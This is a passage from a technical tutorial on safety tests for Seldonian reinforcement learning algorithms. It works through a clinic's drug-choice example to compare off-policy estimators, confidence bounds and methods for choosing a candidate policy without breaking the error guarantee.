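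Thomas tested this on a gridworld, a toy problem in which a program moves around a small grid, using 500,000 histories of up to 100 steps. The new policy's true return was 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary importance sampling and the per-decision version both recovered that figure on average, but estimates from single histories reached 68.3 with the ordinary method and ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 with the per-decision version. Most of this benefit disappeared when Thomas shifted the rewards so that none was negative, as his confidence bounds required. The per-decision version's largest estimate then rose to 60.5, because most of the shifted return came at the end of a history, where the two methods use the same weight. For the same reason, the per-decision version helps little with harm that occurs late.

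Weighted importance sampling divides the summed scores by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. Even a huge weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate stays within the range of the observed outcomes. However, the estimate is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's outcome, whatever the new policy is. The bias fades as data accumulate if the old policy supports the new one. Without support, the estimate can converge to a value that is too high or too low.

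Because of this bias, weighted importance sampling is better suited to searching for a candidate policy than to an exact safety test. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used it to rank policies but used ordinary importance sampling in the safety test, on which the guarantee depends.

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction of the harm under the new policy, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged records. It is called doubly robust because either accurate weights or an accurate model is enough to keep its bias small. If the clinic knows the old policy's probabilities and fits the model to separate records, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor. Jiang and Li extended the method from bandits to sequences of decisions in 2015. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement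 Learning* extended Jiang and Li's estimator and reported mean squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods.

How much a model helps depends on how predictable the harm is. The table gives the variance per record for "always B". The doubly robust figures use a model that predicts each treatment's bleeding rate perfectly, and the weighted importance sampling figures are large-sample approximations.

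| Method | Scoring bleeds | Scoring patients who did not bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone B and count | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.200 | 8.84 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 0.196 | 0.196 |

When the clinic scores bleeds, the doubly robust and weighted estimators barely reduce the variance. Most of it comes from not knowing which patients on B will bleed, which a model of average rates cannot predict. A model that identified high-risk patients could help more. When the clinic scores patients who did not bleed, both estimators remove nearly all the extra variance, but they also lose the protection against untried treatments. For "always C", the doubly robust estimate would be the model's prediction, with no records to correct it, and the weighted estimate would be zero divided by zero.

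### Evaluation with a guarantee

A safety test requires a high-confidence bound, not just an estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas et al., 2015) was the first paper to compute such bounds from importance-weighted returns in sequential problems. It used ordinary importance sampling and no model, although the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this early work as using doubly robust corrections.

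The main obstacle was the range of the weighted returns. In a version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 histories, each 20 steps long. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. One standard bound, which depends on the possible range, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return, although returns in this problem cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues then capped large values at a threshold chosen using a twentieth of the data, and obtained a lower bound of 0.154 at 95% confidence.

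Capping is valid here because it can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. It doesn't work for an upper bound on harm, because it would discount the records that suggest danger. The clinic would have to apply capping to the rate of not bleeding instead, which increases the variance.

Thomas and colleagues also tried their method on a simulator built from the website data of a Fortune 50 company, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the new one earned about 0.086. It took 2 million histories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its click rate was then only 0.077. With 5 million histories, the bound rose to 0.0803. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that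 much data within weeks, which few clinics could do.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argued that such methods could need impractical amounts of data in fields like robotics, and proposed approximate bounds based on a model of the environment. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a similar idea for problems small enough to list every state. It fits a model to the data, uses the model to simulate many new datasets, and forms an interval from the spread of the resulting errors. A safety test that relied on such an approximation would be quasi-Seldonian.

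*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated histories to the real ones. To evaluate a policy across a whole population, it averages the simulated returns and then uses the real data to correct for the simulator's errors. In tests that included inventory control, sepsis treatment and hospital records, its intervals contained the true values as often as intended and were at least as tight as those of methods that used real data alone. The proofs guarantee this coverage only in the limit of large samples or to within a small error, so a safety test built on these intervals would also be quasi-Seldonian.

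For contextual bandits, *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) offers both kinds of guarantee. It scores each record by the difference from a baseline policy, as in the clinic's calculation. The exact version uses importance sampling and holds for any number of records. The approximate version uses doubly robust estimates and holds only as the number of records grows without limit. The approximate version performed better in the paper's tests on a company's text-message notifications.

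Doubly robust estimates can still have an exact guarantee, however. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) limits how large the doubly robust scores get, using one version for lower bounds and another for upper bounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, its intervals hold at every sample size simultaneously.

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, derive a lower bound on a policy's reward that adapts to the spread of the weighted rewards without tuning. They note that an upper bound is not straightforward for quantities with no known maximum. This makes it difficult to limit harm when the weights can be very large, because limiting harm requires an upper bound. Their method can still give an upper bound on a policy's value when the rewards, before weighting, lie between 0 and 1.

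Changing how the data is collected can reduce the variance more than using a better formula. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) studies how to design the data-collecting policy so that later estimates vary less. If the clinic had given B to 30% of its patients instead of 10%, the variance of the ordinary importance sampling estimate for "always B" would have been 0.066 instead of 0.20.

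## Choose the confidence bound

The safety test adds an allowance for chance to the estimate of g and checks that the total is at most zero. Different formulas give very different allowances for the same records because they rely on different assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

For "always B", the clinic scores each record by the difference from the old policy, as before, and subtracts the tolerance of 0.005. The true mean score is −0.032 and the variance is 0.206, so if the records match the true rates, "always B" passes once the allowance falls to 0.032. In the formulas below, n is the number of records in the safety data, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The range, b, is the largest possible score minus the smallest, which is 10 here because a bleed on B scores ten points more than a bleed on A.

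### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality of 1963:

x̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This bound requires only independent records and a known range. Because the formula doesn't use s, the allowance has to be large enough for the worst case, in which the scores cluster at the two ends of the range. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes the bound conservative when outcomes cluster away from the ends. The clinic's scores do this because the patients who don't bleed, about 95% of the total, all get the same score.

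Bennett's inequality uses the true standard deviation, σ, and gives a smaller allowance when the scores vary little:

x̄ + σ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) + b ln(1/δ) / 3n

But nobody knows σ. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the standard deviation in the sample instead, at the price of larger constants:

x̄ + s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

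This is the empirical Bernstein bound, which needs the same assumptions as Hoeffding's. It divides the range by n instead of √n, so the range matters less and less as data accumulate. With the clinic's 1,000 records, the range still accounts for 0.086 of the 0.125 allowance.

The range grows when the old policy rarely chose an action. If the clinic had given B to one patient in a hundred, a bleed on B would score 99 and b would be 100. Cho and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound for the exact version of their method, and their range term is roughly 2 divided by the lowest probability any patient had of receiving any treatment.

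With long sequences of decisions, the range can become useless. For the mountain-car data described earlier, the empirical Bernstein lower bound on a return that cannot be negative was −129,703. Thomas and colleagues therefore replaced every score x by y, the smaller of x and a threshold c, and computed

ȳ − s_y √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

where ȳ and s_y are the average and standard deviation of the capped scores. The threshold has taken the place of the range. This truncated bound requires independent scores that are never negative, and the user has to choose c without looking at the records that go into the formula. A low threshold removes too much of the average, while a high one has the same effect as a large range. The best value for the mountain-car data was around 100. An older bound, Anderson's inequality, depends on the largest value observed and not on the largest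 possible. It gave 0.055 for the same data, against 0.154 for the truncated bound, and it is valid only if a single policy produced all the histories.

Capping the weights cannot give an upper bound on harm, so the clinic would have to put a lower bound on the rate of not bleeding, as Ryu and colleagues do for rewards between 0 and 1. If r is the harm in a record and w is its weight, the expected value of w(1 − r) is 1 minus the policy's harm rate. A lower bound on that expected value therefore gives an upper bound on harm without requiring any limit on the weights.

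### Bounds that rely on an approximation

Student's t gives a much smaller allowance:

x̄ + t s / √n

Here t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05. This bound does not use the range, but it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which UMass Amherst considers reasonable when the sample is large enough. A safety test that uses this bound is quasi-Seldonian.

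The bootstrap estimates how much the average varies by drawing new datasets from the existing one. The user picks n records at random from the safety data, returning each one before picking the next, and computes their average. After 2,000 repetitions, the simplest upper bound is the 95th percentile of the 2,000 averages. The bias-corrected and accelerated version, BCa, uses a different percentile:

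Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its 1 − δ percentile, 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The bias correction z₀ is the value for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of the resampled averages that lie below x̄. The other correction, a, measures skew, the extent to which one tail of the distribution is longer than the other:

a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / 6[ Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)² ]^(3/2)

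In this formula, yᵢ is the average of all records except record i, and ȳ is the mean of those averages. If z₀ and a are both zero, BCa returns the 95th percentile. The method relies on the sample resembling the population it came from.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared these two methods with the truncated bound. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They chose this distribution because it resembles that of importance-weighted returns. From each sample, they computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, then counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean. A valid method should make this error in at most 5% of trials.

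The truncated bound never made an error in 100,000 trials, so it is much more cautious than the user asked for. The t bound's error rate was well under 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's stayed near 5% at every sample size. Thomas and colleagues note that BCa is common in medical research, but that neither BCa nor the t bound, which are both approximate, is guaranteed to keep its error rate below δ on other distributions.

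The experiment gives limited evidence about harm because it tested only lower bounds and used a gamma distribution that is only mildly skewed. Its skewness is 1.4, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution and about 15 for the clinic's "always B" scores.

### How many records "always B" would need

The table compares the three upper bounds for "always B" at δ = 0.05. The figures are calculated from the clinic's invented rates, not taken from a study, and assume that the sample mean and variance equal their true values. Real samples vary, so a clinic would need more data to pass reliably.

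| Bound | Allowance at 1,000 records | Records needed to pass | Bleeds on B expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.387 | 146,000 | 292 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.125 | 5,570 | 11 |
| Student's t (normal approximation) | 0.024 | 545 | 1 |

The t bound needs about a tenth as many records as the empirical Bernstein bound and less than a two-hundredth as many as Hoeffding's. A clinic with 1,000 records could switch to the better drug using the t bound, but would get No Solution Found (NSF) with either of the others. If the clinic knew the true variance, it could avoid much of the extra data that those two approximation-free bounds require, because Bennett's inequality would need only about 1,780 records.

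But the clinic should be wary of the last column. Its 545 records would include only about 55 patients on B, and one of them would be expected to bleed. One event gives little information about a rate, so the small allowance must come from the assumption of normality.

### The t bound fails when harm is rare

Suppose that B in fact causes serious bleeding in 8% of patients. The old policy's harm rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.053, so the limit is 0.058, and "always B" is unsafe. The clinic tests "always B" on 100 records.

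The chance that a record shows a bleed on B is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, so the chance that none of the hundred records shows one is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 0.45. In those datasets the only bleeds are on A, and they count in B's favour. With five bleeds on A, the average score is −0.055 and the t bound adds an allowance of only 0.036, so "always B" passes. It passes whenever no one bled on B, except in the few datasets with exactly one bleed on A. The t test therefore approves an unsafe policy in about 43% of datasets, although the user asked for at most 5%.

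BCa does slightly worse, at about 45%. If nobody in the records bled on B, nobody in any of the 2,000 resampled datasets did either, and every resampled average favours B.

More records help, but 545 would still not be enough. If B's true bleeding rate were 5.6%, just over the limit, "always B" would pass the t test in about 13% of datasets of that size.

These errors arise because the average and the standard deviation come from the same records. When the rare bleeds on B are missing from those records, both are too low, so the allowance is smallest in the datasets where the estimate is most misleading. With B at 8%, the scores have a true standard deviation of 0.83, but a sample with no bleeds on B typically gives about 0.21.

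The same link between the average and the standard deviation has the opposite effect on a lower bound for returns. A lower bound fails when the average is too high, usually because the sample contains a few huge weighted returns. Those returns also inflate the standard deviation, so the t bound subtracts more and stays below the true mean. This is why the t bound looked conservative in the gamma experiment. If Thomas and colleagues had bounded the same distribution from above, the t bound would have failed too often, at a rate of roughly 8% with 20 draws according to a standard correction for skewness. The early work on high-confidence improvement bounded returns from below, so the t test's good results there don't carry over to a test that bounds rare harm from above.

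*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found a related problem in the testing of language models, where people often put normal-theory error bars on a model's score. The paper drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated test results for each, and checked how often different intervals contained the true rate. With few questions, the normal-theory intervals contained it less often than their stated confidence level. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, matched their stated level. But these results are averages over the 100 rates, and a Seldonian algorithm has to keep its error rate below δ whatever the true rate is. The paper's full title advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare harm, the number of records is the wrong basis for deciding whether to use the approximation, because several hundred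 records may contain one harm or none.

### Count rare harms exactly

If every record counts as either harm or no harm, the clinic doesn't need an approximation. Suppose it observes k harms in n independent trials of a treatment. The exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the harm rate p at which k or fewer harms would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

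where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. A computer finds p in an instant. With no harms at all, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

which is about 3/n at δ = 0.05. In the 100 records above, about ten patients received B and none of them bled. The exact bound on B's bleeding rate is then 26%, far too high for "always B" to pass.

The 3/n rule shows how much data it takes to rule out rare harm. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a policy needs about 2,995 trials without a single harm. One harm raises the 3 to about 4.7, and the policy then needs over 4,700 trials. The trials must be of actions the new policy would take, so a clinic that gave B to one patient in ten would need about 30,000 records to get 2,995 patients on B.

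For its relative constraint, the clinic can put one exact bound on each treatment. The difference between "always B" and the old policy is 0.9 times the difference between B's rate and A's. So the clinic finds an upper bound for B and a lower bound for A, each with an error probability of 0.025, and combines them. Suppose it has 2,500 records, with 5 bleeds among 250 patients on B and 112 among 2,250 on A. B's rate is at most 0.0461 and A's is at least 0.0412, which gives

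0.9 × (0.0461 − 0.0412) − 0.005 ≈ −0.0006

and "always B" passes. If the bleeds matched their true rates, about 2,400 records would be enough. That is more than four times what the t bound needs, but less than half of what empirical Bernstein needs, and the guarantee is exact.

When a policy uses facts about the patient, records have different weights, so the clinic cannot simply count them. It can first thin the data by keeping each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The remaining records look as if the new policy had produced them. For "always B", this keeps the one record in ten where the patient was on B. For the earlier 20-day dosing policy, it would keep about one history in 127,000.

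### Bet against the limit

A newer family of bounds works directly with weighted scores and uses data more efficiently than empirical Bernstein. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a game in which a statistician tests a possible value of the mean by betting against it, record by record, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. Winning a lot of money is good evidence that the value is wrong.

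The clinic wants to rule out that g is zero or more. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and each record multiplies the stake by

1 − λ × score

where the score already includes the tolerance and λ is the size of the bet. The largest score is 8.995, so λ must stay below about 0.111 to keep the stake from going negative. If "always B" is unsafe or exactly on the limit, the average score is zero or more, and the stake cannot grow on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. So if the stake ends at 20 or more, the clinic can pass the policy with δ = 0.05. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

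With λ = 0.05, each bleed on A multiplies the stake by 1.05, each bleed on B multiplies it by 0.55, and each patient who doesn't bleed adds 0.025% to it. After the 2,500 records from the last example, the stake would be about 22, so "always B" would pass. After the 100 records that the t test got wrong, with no bleeds on B and five on A, the stake would be about 1.3, and the clinic would get NSF.

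If bleeds occurred exactly at their true rates, a bet of 0.05 would need about 2,400 records and the best fixed bet, 0.069, about 2,130. The clinic doesn't know the best bet in advance, but it can estimate it from the candidate data. Bets may also change between records, as long as each bet depends only on earlier records. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest basing the bet on the spread of the scores so far and capping it at half or three quarters of the largest bet allowed. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which uses a betting bound in a test for policy improvement, splits the stake equally over several fixed bet sizes. It notes that betting bounds are often tighter for skewed quantities such as importance-sampling estimates.

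To get a confidence interval and not just a pass or fail, the statistician plays one game for every possible value of the mean and keeps the values that the bets have not ruled out. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this procedure with particular bets. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, better bets gave clearly narrower intervals than Hoeffding or Bernstein when the data had low variance and were lopsided. Betting gained little when the data were like tosses of a fair coin, where Hoeffding's inequality is already close to the best possible.

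*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improves the method for users who know beforehand how many records they have. It sets each bet according to how many records remain and how much the stake still has to grow, and it stops betting once the stake reaches the target. With a fixed bet, the stake can reach the target and then fall below it again. Voráček and Orabona prove that recalculating Hoeffding's bets in this way never widens the interval, though how much it narrows the interval in general is an open question.

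Voráček and Orabona also compared their full method with the t test and the exact binomial bound, simulating each case 1,000 times. On one skewed distribution, the t test gave shorter intervals, but they contained the true mean much less often than the stated confidence level requires. On yes-or-no outcomes, with 30 or 1,000 samples, the betting intervals were close to the best that any method can achieve, although they were not designed for such data. All the simulated values lay between 0 and 1 and none carried importance weights, so the clinic's very skewed scores would be a harder case.

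The clinic has to choose one bound and the size of its bets before it looks at the safety data. If it computed several bounds and used whichever let the policy pass, each would add its own chance of error, and the total could exceed δ.

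## Pick one candidate policy to test

So far, the clinic has tested "always B", a policy it chose before looking at any records. If the policy can depend on age, kidney function and other facts about each patient, there are thousands of possible policies, and the clinic needs its records to choose among them. But if it uses the same records to choose a policy and to compute a confidence bound on that policy's harm, the bound can fail far more often than δ allows.

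### Keep the safety data out of the search

The multiple comparisons problem arises here because each additional policy tested on the same data increases the possible error rate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies at level δ can raise the error rate to 2δ.

Chance can easily mislead a search. Suppose again that B causes bleeding in 8% of patients, and that 8 of the 100 patients on B in the clinic's records bled. The records also hold 128 yes-or-no facts about each patient that are unrelated to bleeding, and each fact splits the patients in half. Each fact has a 1 in 128 chance of putting all eight bleeds on the same side, so about one fact should do so. A search would find this fact and propose giving B to everyone on the side with no bleeds and A to the rest. The true bleeding rate of this policy is 6.5%, above the limit of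 5.8%, even though no patient on that side who received B bled in the records. In 1,000 fresh records, about 50 patients on that side would have received B, and about four of them would have bled.

Splitting the data solves this problem. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces the idea to at least 1975 and notes that the selection can be as informal as an analyst exploring the data.

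The drawback is that the data used to choose the candidate contribute nothing to the bound. According to *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020), if a fraction f of the data goes to selection, the interval's width grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − f). Using a fifth of the data for selection makes the interval about 12% wider, and using half makes it 41% wider.

The result also depends on which records go in which part, so *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) recommends repeating the test over several random splits and accepting the conclusion if at least half of them support it. That works for the paper's question, which is whether an existing algorithm can be improved at all. It is harder to apply when the clinic needs one policy to use, because each split may produce a different candidate. If the clinic kept drawing new splits until a candidate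 passed, it would again be making multiple comparisons.

### Search for a policy that will pass

The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues puts one fifth of the histories in the candidate data and four fifths in the safety data. It requires the new policy's return to meet a minimum, which in the experiments was an estimate of the old policy's return. When it searches for a candidate, it takes the later safety test into account.

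For each policy it considers, the search predicts the bound that the safety test would compute. With the t bound, the prediction is

predicted lower bound = x̄ − t s / √m

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns in the *candidate* data, m is the number of histories in the *safety* data, and t is the same percentile that the test will use. With 1,000 records, the search would take x̄ and s from 200 of them but divide by √800, because the test will have 800.

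The search then scores each policy π:

f(π) = estimated return, if the predicted bound is at or above the floor

f(π) = predicted bound, otherwise

The estimated return comes from weighted importance sampling. A policy predicted to pass will normally score higher than any policy predicted to fail, because the first has an estimated return above the floor and the second has a bound below it. If every policy is predicted to fail, the search can still move towards those closest to passing.

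Thomas and colleagues maximise f with CMA-ES, an optimiser that tries random variations of a policy's parameters and concentrates on the regions with the highest scores. It needs only the scores, so it can handle the jump in f at the point where a policy starts to look likely to pass. The highest-scoring policy becomes the candidate, and the algorithm runs the safety test on it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns NSF without trying the runner-up.

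### Stay close to the old policy when data are scarce

This search works well with plenty of data, but it tends to overfit when there are only a few histories. It then finds a policy that should pass easily, based on the candidate data, but fails on the safety data.

To reduce overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy and the old one:

mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy

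With α = 0, the mixture is the old policy, and with α = 1, the search is unrestricted. The clinic's old policy gives B with probability 0.1. If α is 0.3, the mixed policy can give B with probability between 0.07 and 0.37, so no record can have an importance weight above 3.7, compared with 10 for "always B". A small α prevents the search from fitting noise but also rules out large improvements.

The algorithm chooses α by k-fold cross-validation within the candidate data:

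1. Divide the candidate data into k parts, where k is 20 or half the number of candidate histories, whichever is smaller.
2. For a given α, leave out one part and search for the best mixed policy on the others.
3. Score that policy with f on the part left out.
4. Repeat until each part has been left out once, and average the scores.
5. Choose the α with the highest average, then search again using all the candidate data.

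The user has no settings to tune, but each α tried requires k full searches. The scores are also noisy when data are scarce. With 50 histories, the candidate data contain 10, so each of the five parts has only two.

Thomas and colleagues first tested the algorithm on mountain car without cross-validation, running 100 trials each with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 histories. They compared the truncated bound, which gives an exact guarantee, with the t bound and the BCa bootstrap, whose guarantees are approximate. With the truncated bound, the algorithm never changed the policy at 50 histories but produced a safe improvement at 900. The two approximate bounds needed less data and reached an average return of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 histories. With 5,000 histories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

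The paper reports, without a plot, that adding cross-validation reduced the number of histories needed with the truncated bound from 900 to 400. The size of this reduction is uncertain, because the plotted results jump from 200 histories to 900 and the version without cross-validation might have succeeded somewhere in between. If the reduction is real, it must come from better candidates, since cross-validation doesn't change the safety test. In that case, the 320 histories used for the safety test would have been enough to approve a good policy, but the search was finding bad ones. So NSF can also result from a poor search, even when a safe policy exists and there are enough safety data to approve it.

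These results are for a single pass through a fixed dataset. The same paper describes an incremental version, Daedalus, which repeats the process as new data arrive.

### Make the prediction more cautious

Later Seldonian algorithms use a similar search but deliberately make it more pessimistic. UMass Amherst doubles the allowance for chance when it predicts the result of the safety test:

x̄ + 2 t s / √m ≤ 0

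The safety test still uses the ordinary allowance, so the guarantee doesn't change. UMass Amherst calls the doubling "a hack", needed because the search is overconfident when the reward and the constraint conflict, probably from overfitting the candidate data.

Even a search that didn't overfit would have trouble in that case. If riskier policies earn more reward, the search will select one that is predicted to only just pass. Suppose the ordinary allowance is 0.02 and the candidate's estimated g is −0.02, so the predicted bound is zero. Even if that estimate is correct, the average in the safety data is about equally likely to be above or below −0.02, so the candidate fails about half the time. With a doubled allowance, the search requires an estimate of −0.04 or lower, and a candidate with a true g of −0.04 passes about 95% of the time.

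The drawback for the clinic is a more cautious policy. A policy with a true g of −0.03 would pass about 80% of the time and might earn more reward, but the search would select the safer one. The factor of 2 has no special justification. A larger factor would produce fewer NSFs and smaller improvements.

RobinHood, the algorithm for contextual bandits with fairness constraints, also doubles the allowance during its search. It uses 40% of its training data for the search and 60% for the test.

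### Test a fixed list of policies

The clinic can avoid splitting its data if it lists ℓ policies before looking at any records. It then tests each policy on all the data at level δ/ℓ, using the Bonferroni correction. The chances of error add up to at most δ, so the clinic can return whichever passing policy has the highest estimated reward.

The table compares how many total records "always B" would need in order to pass under the empirical Bernstein bound, if the records matched the clinic's original true rates. The numbers apply when the search finds "always B" and every list includes it.

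| Approach | Total records needed |
|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 5,570 |
| One candidate, a fifth of the data used for the search | 6,960 |
| One candidate, two fifths used for the search | 9,280 |
| List of 2 policies | 6,620 |
| List of 10 policies | 9,050 |
| List of 3,000 policies | 17,700 |

Testing a list of two policies increases the number of records needed slightly less than giving up a fifth of the data does, while testing a list of ten increases it more. Beyond that, the number rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of policies. A search can adjust a policy's parameters continuously, which a finite list doesn't allow.

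*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of candidate policies. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without a plan agreed in advance, as a warehouse robot might have to do among robots running another company's software. The user supplies the candidates, which could come from any training method, and a list of ways the teammates might behave. The algorithm tests every candidate at δ/ℓ and selects the passing one with the highest estimated return.

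This method still splits the data, but only because its estimates are doubly robust. It uses one part to fit a model of the environment and identify the teammate's type, and the other to compute the estimates for the tests.

Zorzi and colleagues compared their algorithm with a baseline that returned the candidate with the highest estimated return and ignored the constraint. They tried three games:

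- **Chain World.** Three agents had to choose matching actions to move along a chain of ten states, and the constraint required a minimum level of agreement. The baseline returned a policy that broke the constraint in 10% to 25% of runs, and the new algorithm never did. With the t bound, it returned a policy in about a quarter of runs from only 20 episodes.
- **Two-player blackjack.** Only one of the four candidates met the constraint. The algorithm needed about 5,000 games before it began to return policies. With very small datasets, the t bound occasionally let an unsafe policy through, but the empirical Bernstein bound did not.
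- **Level-based foraging.** Two players had to collect food together, in a game with more than 31,000 combinations of state and action. The constraint was a floor on the return. With 10,000 episodes, the algorithm returned a policy in about 75% of runs using the t bound and slightly fewer using empirical Bernstein. It never returned an unsafe one.

When Zorzi and colleagues replaced the doubly robust estimates with per-decision importance sampling, which doesn't use a model, the algorithm returned no policy in blackjack, even with 10,000 games. The foraging experiment had only 10 runs for each combination of dataset size and data-collecting policy, so it could easily have missed a failure rate of a few percent.

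The method assumes that, in any given situation, the teammates act the same way whatever policy the agent follows, and that they keep doing so after the data are collected. A teammate that learned to take advantage of a cautious agent would violate this assumption. The method also has to calculate the long-run value of each action exactly, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. Zorzi and colleagues tried replacing this calculation with neural networks and another learned approximation, but neither worked.

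*StepCOPS* (2026), which certifies minimum scores for a fixed list of language-model policies, uses Holm's step-down procedure instead of dividing δ equally. The procedure ranks the policies by the strength of their evidence, then tests the strongest at δ/ℓ, the next at δ/(ℓ − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. The total chance of error is still at most δ. The strongest policy must pass at δ/ℓ under either method, so Holm's procedure returns NSF whenever equal division does. Its only advantage is that more policies may pass, which gives the user more to choose from.

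The correction gets larger when each policy has several constraints that must all hold. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which tests rules for choosing clinical actions, gives each policy one accuracy test and one harm test for each of several patient groups. Ten policies and four groups make 50 tests, so an overall error limit of 0.05 leaves 0.001 for each. The method can use separate data to choose the candidate policies, but it fixes the list before anyone sees the safety results. Adding another policy because the first ones failed would require a new proof that the guarantee still holds.

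### Add noise to the selection and reuse the data

An algorithm can also choose policies and test them on the same records if no single record has much influence on the choice. A selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any selection by at most a factor of e^ε. This definition comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results without revealing anyone's data. When ε is small, the selection reveals little about the dataset's quirks, so the bounds need only a modest correction.

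SNPL, short for safe noisy policy learning, applies this idea to contextual bandits. Cho and colleagues start with a finite list of policies, a goal to improve and one or more "guardrail" outcomes to protect. SNPL then works as follows:

1. Take the policies one at a time and compute a confidence bound for each guardrail. The policy's score is its worst result.
2. Add random noise to the score and keep the policy if the result exceeds a threshold, which is zero plus some random noise of its own.
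3. Stop after keeping a set number of policies, or at the end of the list.
4. Recompute the bounds for the policies kept, using all the data and a stricter error level.
5. Among those that pass on every guardrail, return the one with the best estimated result on the goal. If none passes, return the baseline policy.

The stricter error level is

δ′ = (δ − β) exp( −nε²/2 − ε √( n ln(2/β) / 2 ) )

where n is the number of records and β is any number between 0 and δ. SNPL picks the β that makes δ′ largest. Cho and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.1/√n, which gives a δ′ of about 0.081. They also kept at most ten policies. SNPL therefore had to divide 0.081 among ten policies, while a Bonferroni correction would have had to divide 0.1 among the whole list.

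Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a company's randomised trial of text messages, in which each user had an equal chance of getting either of two treatments. The goal was to keep more users, and the guardrails were that retention must not fall and message costs must not rise by more than 50%. The list contained 2,949 policies. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over the whole list, and with data splitting that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records for selection. They ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing records with replacement from about 13,000.

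With exact bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for the other methods. Its average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, it returned a new policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. None of the policies it returned broke a guardrail. Data splitting with approximate bounds was less reliable on 500 records or fewer, and in the worst case 44% of the new policies it returned were unsafe.

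SNPL's advantage was greatest when the differences between policies were small compared with the noise in the data. With approximate bounds and 4,000 records, the Bonferroni method already achieved a larger average gain. Cho and colleagues also simulated clearer differences between policies, using 1,000 records and a list of 2,500 policies. SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni. Data splitting returned one in 51% of runs when it used a quarter of the records for selection, 40% when it used half, and 21% when it used three quarters.

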